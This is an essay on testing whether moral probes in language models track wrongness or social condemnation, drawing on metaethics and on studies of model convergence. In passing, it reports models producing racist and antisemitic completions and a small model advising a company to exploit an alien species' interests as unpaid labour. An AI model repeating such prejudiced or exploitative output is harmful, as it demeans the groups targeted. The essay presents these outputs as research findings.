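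The talkie developers also trained a modern twin. Their model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, explains that it has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, so that researchers can compare the two. A moral test could work as follows:

1. Fit a moral probe in each model to acts that writers in both periods judged alike, such as stealing a purse and returning a lost one.
2. Check that both probes work on new acts of this kind.
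3. Run them on acts that writers judged differently in the two periods, such as marriage between people of different races.

Interracial marriage should score high in the old model and low in the modern one if the probes find condemnation, and about the same in both if they find wrongness. If they find a blend of the two, the difference should be smaller. The best evidence for the wrongness reading would be an old model that generates text calling interracial marriage bad while its probe gives it the same score as any other wedding.

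So far, the evidence is about models' answers. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences and had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete them. Talkie's completions described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" because racial differences disturb the harmony of a marriage, and spanking a misbehaving child as justifiable. The two models gave opposing answers to 10 of the 12 questions.

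That number overstates how far apart the models are in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested topics. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so they made it choose one. Still, the answers of models like these seem to reflect their training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on pre-1918 text, gives an uglier example. When prompted with a period newspaper phrase about "the Jewish question", one model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

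Historians object that old text is a poor record of what people thought. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) points out that much was never printed, and much of what was has not been digitised. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that a model of old texts may not model the minds of their writers. Talkie's answers matched the direction of the earliest available polls on only five of the eight questions that Yakura and colleagues took from Gallup, though those polls date from the 1930s to the 1960s.

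This objection matters less here than it does for history. If the record reading is right, a probe follows the opinions in the training text, whether or not those opinions were typical. Researchers should therefore measure how often the training text condemns each act instead of relying on polls.

Dissent in the training text is a bigger problem. By 1930, opponents of slavery had been publishing in English for well over a century, so a high score for slavery in talkie would be weak evidence that the probe detects wrongness rather than condemnation. An earlier cut-off would help, but the text would still include some early critics. Even if a probe's scores contradicted most of the model's training text, they might reflect the judgment of a minority whose view later prevailed.

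The two models' training data may also contain different facts. Text from 1930 or earlier doesn't include later research on how beatings affect children, so the two probes could give different results for spanking even if both detect wrongness. The test is safest with acts whose main effects people already understood at the time. Researchers should also probe the base version of talkie, because the developers trained the conversational version partly on another language model's ratings, which could have introduced modern opinions.

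### What surveys leave unexplained

Instead of changing opinion, researchers can measure it and see what remains. They would survey several groups about a few hundred acts, then predict the probe's score for each act from the groups' condemnation rates. With two groups, A and B, the regression is

s(x) = β₀ + β_A c_A(x) + β_B c_B(x) + r(x)

Here s(x) is the probe's score for act x before the function σ turns it into a probability, and c_A and c_B are the two groups' condemnation rates. The weights β are the ones that give the regression its best fit. The remainder r(x) is the part of the score that the groups' opinions don't explain.

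Suppose the best fit is s = −3 + 4c_A + 2c_B. These figures are invented:

| Act | c_A | c_B | Predicted score | Actual score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at a grandparent | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Releasing a goldfish into a pond | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The groups' opinions almost completely explain the score for swearing, but not the score for the goldfish, which is much higher than we would expect from two groups who mostly don't know about the damage it can do.

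The record reading predicts small remainders with no moral pattern once the survey covers the right groups. The wrongness reading predicts positive remainders for wrongs that people overlook and negative remainders for harmless acts that people condemn. The mixture reading predicts the same pattern as the wrongness reading but with smaller remainders, so this test can't easily distinguish a mixture from a noisy detector of wrongness.

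A large remainder could still come from the opinion of a group that nobody surveyed. In the goldfish case, adding ecologists to the survey might reduce the remainder to almost nothing.

Defenders of the record reading can't support their view just by adding more and more groups, because a regression with as many groups as acts will usually fit every score exactly, whatever the probe has found. Researchers should fit the weights on some acts, test the predictions on others, and add a group only if its writing plausibly appears in the training text.

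Survey error can also create a false pattern. If 50 people answer a question and half of them condemn the act, the condemnation rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07. With 1,000 respondents, it falls to about 0.016. Errors in the rates usually make the regression underestimate the overall effect of opinion, so some of that effect stays in the remainder and can look like wrongness even when the probe detects only condemnation.

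*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared models' answers in nine languages about how acceptable various acts are. When a scenario about officials or organisations abusing their power was ambiguous, the ratings were harsher in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. This pattern roughly follows perceived corruption in the countries where those languages are spoken. But a corruption index doesn't measure how many people condemn an act, and a regression on probe scores would need that information for every act.

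### Erasing condemnation

Concept erasure, which removes the information a linear classifier needs to predict a label, offers another way to take opinion out. The actions, the labels and the type of probe stay the same, and only the directions that researchers remove change:

1. Fit probes that predict how strongly each group condemns an action.
2. Erase the directions they use.
3. Fit a new moral probe to what is left and test it on new actions.
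4. Repeat the procedure after erasing the same number of random directions.

The figures below are invented, and guessing would give 50%.

| Activations | Accuracy, first outcome | Accuracy, second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 95% |
| Random directions erased | 94% | 94% |
| Condemnation directions erased | 55% | 85% |

If erasing condemnation from the activations removes 40 of the 45 percentage points by which the probe beat guessing, the probe probably relied almost entirely on condemnation. If erasing it removes only 10 points, something else in the activations, possibly wrongness, also predicts the labels.

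Erasing condemnation from a model's representations can't reliably show whether a probe finds what is wrong or what people say is wrong if researchers test it on ordinary actions. The moral labels are themselves people's verdicts, so removing everything that predicts those verdicts should bring the probe's accuracy close to 50% whatever the model represents. Erasing condemnation may also erase wrongness, because the two are so closely correlated.

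The small activation used to illustrate the mixture reading shows why. If its two numbers, w for wrongness and c for condemnation, agree on every action, all condemned actions are at (1, 1) and the others are at (−1, −1). The direction that predicts condemnation is then (1, 1), and erasing it moves every action to (0, 0). A new probe can no longer distinguish wrong actions from the others, even though the model represented wrongness separately from condemnation.

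The solution is to find the condemnation direction using actions on which wrongness (w) and condemnation (c) often differ. Suppose half of the condemned actions and half of the accepted ones are wrong. The condemned actions then average (0, 1) and the accepted ones average (0, −1), so the direction that predicts condemnation is (0, 1). Erasing it removes c and leaves w.

This design makes the two outcomes more informative. If the activation contains only condemnation, a new probe's accuracy should fall to about 55%. If it also contains wrongness, accuracy should stay at 85% or higher, because w still matches most of the ordinary labels. The original probe can then help separate the wrongness reading from the mixture reading. If it adds w and c in equal parts, erasing c would raise the score of a wrong action that people accept. If it uses only w, that score would already be high, and erasing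 c would not change it.

It is hard to find enough actions on which wrongness and condemnation differ. Some could be acts that people misjudge because they have the facts wrong, such as releasing a goldfish. But a direction found from a few dozen unusual actions will be imprecise, and it may capture their subject matter rather than wrongness or condemnation.

The 85% outcome could also have other explanations. The erasure may have missed some of the information about condemnation, which researchers can check by trying to predict condemnation again after the erasure. The remaining information could also reflect the views of a group outside the survey, as in the regression.

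Random directions are also an easy comparison to beat. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, erasing ten random directions removes on average only about 0.2% (10/4,096) of the squared length of any given direction. A harder comparison would erase directions for features the model clearly represents, such as the sentence's topic or length. When Liga and colleagues removed attention heads, they took a similar precaution by also drawing random heads from the same layers as the heads they were testing.

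### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A direction could pass all of these tests and still have no effect on the model's moral judgments. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz looked for this kind of gap by comparing the base and assistant versions of Google's Gemma 3 4B. They took 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote several versions of each with the same events, including one sympathetic to the person who acted and one that condemned them.

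They then measured how much the sympathetic version raised the log-odds of the model answering "Yes" rather than "No" when asked about the action. They also fitted probes to tell the two versions apart, and compared the direction separating the versions with the direction separating "Yes" from "No".

| Measure | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at telling the versions apart | 92% | 97% |
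| Cosine between the two directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Rise in the log-odds of "Yes" | 0.04 | 12.18 |

A probe could detect the moral framing in both models, but the framing changed only the assistant's judgment. Ten attention heads accounted for much of the effect. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, the rise in log-odds fell from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The framing also changed the verdicts of the nine other assistant models the researchers tested.

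A successful probe on a base model doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers a moral question. But the model may use it in other tasks. Base models have little practice at answering yes-or-no questions, and the same framing might affect how they continue a story. Liga and colleagues had models complete sentences rather than answer yes-or-no questions, and the direction that shifted the models' moral judgments did so in base models as well as assistants, so instruction tuning doesn't seem necessary for evaluative information in general to affect a verdict.

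The exceptions in the Gemma study were 17 of the 100 dilemmas, in which the assistant judged the action less favourably in the sympathetic version. In 15 of these, the sympathetic version was the wrongdoer's own account, such as a war criminal's or an abusive parent's. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the assistant was responding to the act and not to the narrator's attitude. This fits the view that moral probes find what is wrong, but a model that had learned what most people condemn would probably also reject a war criminal's excuses.

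To test the readings causally, researchers could ask the model two questions about the same act in Varn: whether it is wrong, and whether people there think it is wrong. They would leave the prompt unchanged and steer the model along the moral probe's direction. If the direction represents wrongness, steering should change the first answer much more than the second. If it represents local condemnation, the second answer should change, and the first may change with it. If it represents a blend, both should change. Steele and colleagues used this method to find components that separate a character's belief about a cup's colour from its real colour, so it can work when the model keeps the two apart.

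Average condemnation is again hard to rule out, because it could affect the first answer but not the second. A third question, about what most people in the world think, would help if the model can distinguish that from what is wrong.

Steering might also change how readily the model approves of anything. In the Gemma assistant, the framing direction overlapped with the directions for "true" against "false" and "correct" against "incorrect" as well as "right" against "wrong", but hardly at all with those for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". Asking both whether the act is wrong and whether it is acceptable would reveal a tendency to say yes regardless of the question.

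The result may also depend on the layer. Konrad and colleagues erased four framing directions after removing their overlap with the yes-or-no direction. This reduced the effect of framing by 82% at layers 20 and 25, compared with at most 23% for random directions. At layer 28 it reduced the effect by only 52%, because the framing had largely merged with the model's answer. Wrongness and condemnation could likewise be separate in the middle of a network and merge just before the model gives its verdict.

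## What perspective-free structure would add to arguments from convergence

Suppose researchers ran tests like these and found a direction that classifies acts the same way regardless of whose view the model is representing. Some people would take this as evidence that morality is objective, especially if many models had the same direction. This would be a new version of the old argument that when people reach the same answer independently, they have probably found something real.

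### Why people might come to agree about ethics

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), accepts this reasoning for science but not for ethics. If scientists around the world agree that the continents move, the best explanation may be that the continents do move. Williams allows that people may well come to agree on general questions of right and wrong, but he sees no hope of explaining that agreement in a similar way. Suppose one empire taught every child the same moral code. Everyone would accept the code because they had been taught it, whether or not it was correct.

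Williams bases the contrast on what he calls the absolute conception of the world, the part of our picture of the world that depends least on our own point of view. Even investigators very different from us might therefore arrive at it. Mass probably belongs to it and green does not, because creatures with other eyes might have no such concept. People still know that grass is green. The science of vision explains why they see it that way, and the same explanation shows that colour vision is a reliable guide to the physical world.

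An explanation of people's moral beliefs would show how they learn to find their way around a social world. But there are many social worlds, and the explanation wouldn't show which of them is best. His argument therefore has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agreement is evidence that a view is true only if the view's truth helps to explain the agreement.
2. The best explanation of agreement on general moral questions would not involve the truth of the answers.
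3. So even complete agreement on these questions would not show that people had discovered how things are.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, rejects the second premise. Huemer is a moral realist, someone who thinks that some moral claims are objectively true and that people can know some of them. His evidence is historical. Over several centuries, most societies turned against slavery, torture, conquest and dictatorship, and gave women the vote. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, partly, he thinks, because people came to see fewer things as reasons to kill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

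1. Moral opinion in nearly every country has moved towards liberal values, by which he means the equal standing of persons, respect for individuals and opposition to needless violence.
2. The changes fit together and have gone in the same direction for centuries, so they probably have a common explanation.
3. Genes change too slowly to explain them, and pointing to a change in culture only raises the question of why the culture changed.
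4. We would expect these changes if liberal values are roughly correct and people have an imperfect ability to recognise moral truths.
5. So liberal values are probably roughly correct, and people can recognise some moral truths.

Huemer argues that at any time a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and persuade the rest to take a small step, so no one has to see the whole truth at once. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers went further. Huemer's account also doesn't require moral facts to cause anything. He compares moral knowledge to mathematics, where people reach reliable beliefs although numbers have no physical effects.

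Williams and Huemer also disagree about whether anyone can explain moral mistakes. A theory of vision explains optical illusions, but Williams argues that no ethical theory could similarly explain why people hold beliefs that are mistaken according to that theory. Huemer offers such an explanation. He argues that evolution and custom both lead people to favour their own group, and that liberal values go against that bias.

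The third step is the weakest, because genes and random cultural change are not the only alternatives. Powerful liberal countries could have spread a coherent set of values through trade, schooling and conquest, whether or not the values were correct. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) argues that the historical record fits antirealism better, and that antirealists have underappreciated some of the ways they can explain it.

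### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about neural networks. It proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and relates this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. It gives three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

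Their main test compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Suppose there are 1,000 captioned pictures. For each one, we find the 10 other captions that the language model represents most similarly to its caption, and the 10 other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly to the picture itself. If 2 of those captions belong to 2 of those pictures, the score is 0.2, while chance would give about 0.01. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

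In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measure similarity. Larger models produce activations with more dimensions, and many measures give unrelated activations a higher score when they have more dimensions. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each require 1,024 comparisons and two with 80 require 6,400, which gives the larger pair more chances to match by luck.

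Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the data, so that captions no longer went with their own pictures, and recalculating the best match each time. They counted only similarity above a level the shuffled data rarely exceeded. After this correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from the team's university, EPFL, Brbić sums up what models share as "who is near whom".

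The correction is itself disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a best match taken over many layers can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with language model size. They conclude that convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

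Even perfect agreement about distances would not reveal either model's moral verdicts. Suppose one model places a lie at −2 on some axis, a theft at −3 and a rescue at 4, while another places them at 2, 3 and −4. The distances between the three acts are 1, 6 and 7 in both models. These measures can show that both models group lying with theft and apart from rescue, but not which group either model treats as wrong.

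Whether convergence reflects reality is also easier to check in some fields than in others. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues compared models on images and spectra of galaxies. The better probes recovered physical quantities such as a galaxy's mass, the more the models agreed about close neighbours. Astronomers measure those quantities independently, so they can tell whether models that agree are also right, but there is no such measurement for wrongness.

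Huh and colleagues do not extend their hypothesis to ethics, and they give belief in free speech as an example of something easy to write and hard to photograph. A picture of a dog and the caption "a dog" both record the same animal, but a picture of a slap does not record whether the slap was wrong. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and rejects the Platonic interpretation as unmotivated, although it accepts that models' representations align.

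### An experiment with invented aliens

One informal experiment tested whether models converge on the same values as they get better at reasoning. The experimenter invented an intelligent alien species, the Veth, so that no existing consensus would cover the case. The models had to advise a mining company on whether to use the Veth as unpaid labour. The prompt presented this as a business decision with no legal risk and included an instruction to reason from first principles.

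The experimenter prompted each model 20 times and classified 50% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers as clear rejections of the plan, 55% of Llama 3.3 70B's, 70% of Llama 4 Scout's and 80% of Qwen 3 32B's. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which the experimenter ranked as the most capable, declined to answer every time. When the experimenter added a threat to shut the model down for rejecting the plan, the share of clear rejections rose to 80% for Scout and fell to 75% for Qwen.

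The order roughly fits the hypothesis, but with 20 answers a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Inventing a species also does little to remove the influence of human opinion, because training text is full of arguments against slavery and stories about mistreated aliens, and a more capable model should be better at applying them to a new case. In one answer, the smallest Llama model correctly identified the aliens' interests and then treated those interests as something for the company to exploit. Recognising interests is evidently not enough to produce the verdict, and the models that did reach it may have learned from human writers how much those interests should count.

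### Counting independent witnesses

If eight newspapers print the same story, they are eight witnesses only if each sent its own reporter. If they all copied one news agency, there is one witness. Language models are more like the second case, because they learn from much of the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the problem with a formula from survey statistics:

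n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models, r is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of models with independent errors that would be equally informative. To derive the formula, suppose each model's error has variance σ². The average of n independent errors then has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff and solving for n_eff gives the formula.

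Eight models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as 8 / (1 + 6.3), or about 1.1 independent models. Adding more models barely helps, since the effective number of independent models, n_eff, can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.1 here.

Measured correlations are lower but still large. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models on choosing the better of two responses, while Kohli's main test was judging whether one sentence follows from another.

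| Panel | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one question. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did. Their experiment does not identify the cause, though shared training text is an obvious candidate.

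Applying the formula to moral verdicts is also difficult because r is a correlation between errors, and researchers need correct answers to find the errors. Kohli used the majority answer of 100 people as the correct answer to each question, but a majority's moral verdicts only show what people condemn. Without an independent set of answers, researchers can't tell whether models that always agree are all correct or have all learned the same mistake. The 0.9 in the example is therefore an assumption.

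Models can also agree while missing a distinction that people make. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, 21 of 23 models represented respect for authority and subversion of it as similar rather than opposite. This may be because both concern authority, but the models' agreement doesn't show that there is no moral difference between respecting authority and subverting it.

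Agreement doesn't show that a representation is independent of perspective, either. The eight models that Kozlowski and colleagues tested agreed closely on how liberal and conservative views differ. Models can thus converge on an accurate account of a disagreement without converging on how to resolve it. Yu and colleagues found that nearly all of their 14 models kept care and sanctity distinct, but conclude only that language alone is enough to draw some moral distinctions.

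### What a perspective-free direction would add

A direction that stayed the same across perspectives would be better evidence that probes find what is wrong than agreement among models, because some explanations of moral agreement don't predict such a direction. If researchers found a direction that classified acts the same way whoever was speaking, and that was also much the same in models trained on text with very different moral opinions, average condemnation would explain only the first finding, since it would differ between the training texts.

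We can compare three explanations of why people's moral verdicts overlap. The first is that the verdicts are only a record of separate customs with no common source. The second is that people share a psychology that makes them react alike to things such as cruelty, and there are no moral facts beyond this. The third is that there are moral facts that people partly recognise. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the finding if that explanation is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

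| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the finding | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare record of verdicts | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Shared human psychology | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| Moral facts that people partly recognise | 20% | 70% | 33% |

The three products are 0.04, 0.24 and 0.14, which add up to 0.42. The probability of moral facts therefore rises from 20% to 0.14 / 0.42, or 33%. Almost all of this gain is relative to the bare record. Moral facts go from half as likely as the bare record to 3.5 times as likely. They go only from 0.50 to 0.58 times as likely as shared psychology, because both explanations predict a common core of verdicts.

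If researchers had tested only whether the verdicts change with the speaker, average condemnation could easily explain the result. The chance of the finding, if the probe had picked up only a bare record of what people say is wrong, might then be 40% instead of 10%. The probability of the moral-facts explanation would rise only to 26%, and the probability of the bare-record explanation would still be 30%.

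The finding does little to separate moral facts from shared psychology because all the speakers are human. Williams's absolute conception has to be open to investigators very different from us, and a model trained on human text is not such an investigator. For example, a model could represent grass as green whichever person it was imitating, but the representation would still depend on human eyes. Huh and colleagues describe language models whose representations place colours at much the same distances from one another as human perception does. Photographs don't remove the dependence on human vision, because cameras record colour in three channels chosen to suit it.

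This may be too strict a standard for objectivity. In the lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Hilary Putnam points out that "supply" and "demand" cannot be defined in the language of physics. Economists know things about both, so a moral concept could also fall outside the absolute conception and still apply correctly to the world.

### The realist's reply

A realist can object that shared psychology and moral facts can both help explain why people agree. People agree about where the furniture is partly because they have similar eyes, and that is no reason to doubt that the furniture is there. Similarly, people may react alike to cruelty because they share a psychology that lets them detect what is wrong with it. Naturalists such as Boyd tie morality to human needs, so for them, evidence that human psychology responds to those needs is evidence that people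 can recognise wrongness.

Williams would answer that an account of eyesight shows why it is reliable, while an account of moral reactions shows only that they help people live in one society or another. The realist could reply that a perspective-free core would contain whatever every society needs. Williams partly agrees, since he expects any ethical life to restrain killing, injury and lying, and he thinks facts about human nature offer the only intelligible way to give ethics an objective foundation. But he doubts that these facts would settle much, because the restraints can take very different forms. A direction that marked murder and torture as wrong from every perspective might still leave open whether abortion or eating meat is wrong.

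The content of the core could also help to distinguish moral facts from shared psychology. If Huemer is right that evolution and custom favour one's own group, human psychology should produce a core that protects insiders more than strangers. A core that gave strangers equal weight would be a better sign of moral knowledge. Suppose the chance of finding such a core were 50% if people recognise moral facts and 20% if they only share a psychology. Finding it would then multiply the odds of moral facts over shared psychology by 2.5, compared with about 1.2 for the original finding. Again, these figures are only illustrative.

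Researchers would have to look for this in models trained only on old text, since modern writers often defend equal concern for strangers. An antirealist could add that sympathy and a dislike of inconsistency are also part of human psychology, and together might lead people to extend concern to strangers even if there were no moral facts.

Other views also fit the finding. On some accounts, an act is wrong if informed and impartial people would disapprove of it, much as an object is green if it looks green to normal observers in good light. Wrongness then depends on human responses but not on the speaker's opinion, so someone with this view can accept a perspective-free direction without accepting that wrongness is independent of human beings.

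### If every verdict depended on perspective

Researchers might instead search thoroughly and find that every moral verdict in a model depends on whose view it is representing. With the same invented figures, the chance of finding no perspective-free direction is 90% for a bare record, 40% for shared psychology and 30% for moral facts that people partly recognise. The probability of the moral-facts explanation would then fall from 20% to about 10%, while that of the bare record would rise from 40% to 62%.

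The fall depends on the assumption that moral facts affect what people write. Huemer points out that theories tracing moral beliefs to genes, emotions or culture could not show that there are no moral facts. At most, they could show that people's ways of forming moral beliefs are bad at finding those facts. The same distinction applies to models. A model trained only on religious arguments about whether there is life after death might represent nothing but who believes what. We could not conclude from this that the question has no answer, only that the arguments were a poor way to find it.

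A purely perspective-indexed result would not count against a realist who expects moral facts to leave no mark on text, since that view predicts such a result. But the view conflicts with Huemer's argument, in which people gradually recognise moral truths and persuade others in speech and writing. Huemer's argument loses much of its support if centuries of moral debate show only who believed what, with no further trace of what is right.

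The result would be more damaging because, in several experiments, truth probes kept giving correct answers while a model played someone who was mistaken. If models trained on the same text represented facts independently of the speaker but never did so for moral verdicts, we would need to explain the difference. The explanation could be that there are no moral facts, or that physical facts constrain text in many more ways. For example, a bridge that someone wrongly called safe may collapse, and many people will then write about it, while an unjust practice can last for centuries after someone calls it just.

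A naturalist could accept even this result. The model might represent suffering, deceit and coercion in the same way for every speaker, with only the final verdict depending on perspective. If wrongness consists in such features, the model would represent what makes acts wrong, and only its application of the word "wrong" would change with the speaker. But speakers differ in how much weight they give to suffering, loyalty or freedom, and the naturalist would still have to show which weights are correct.
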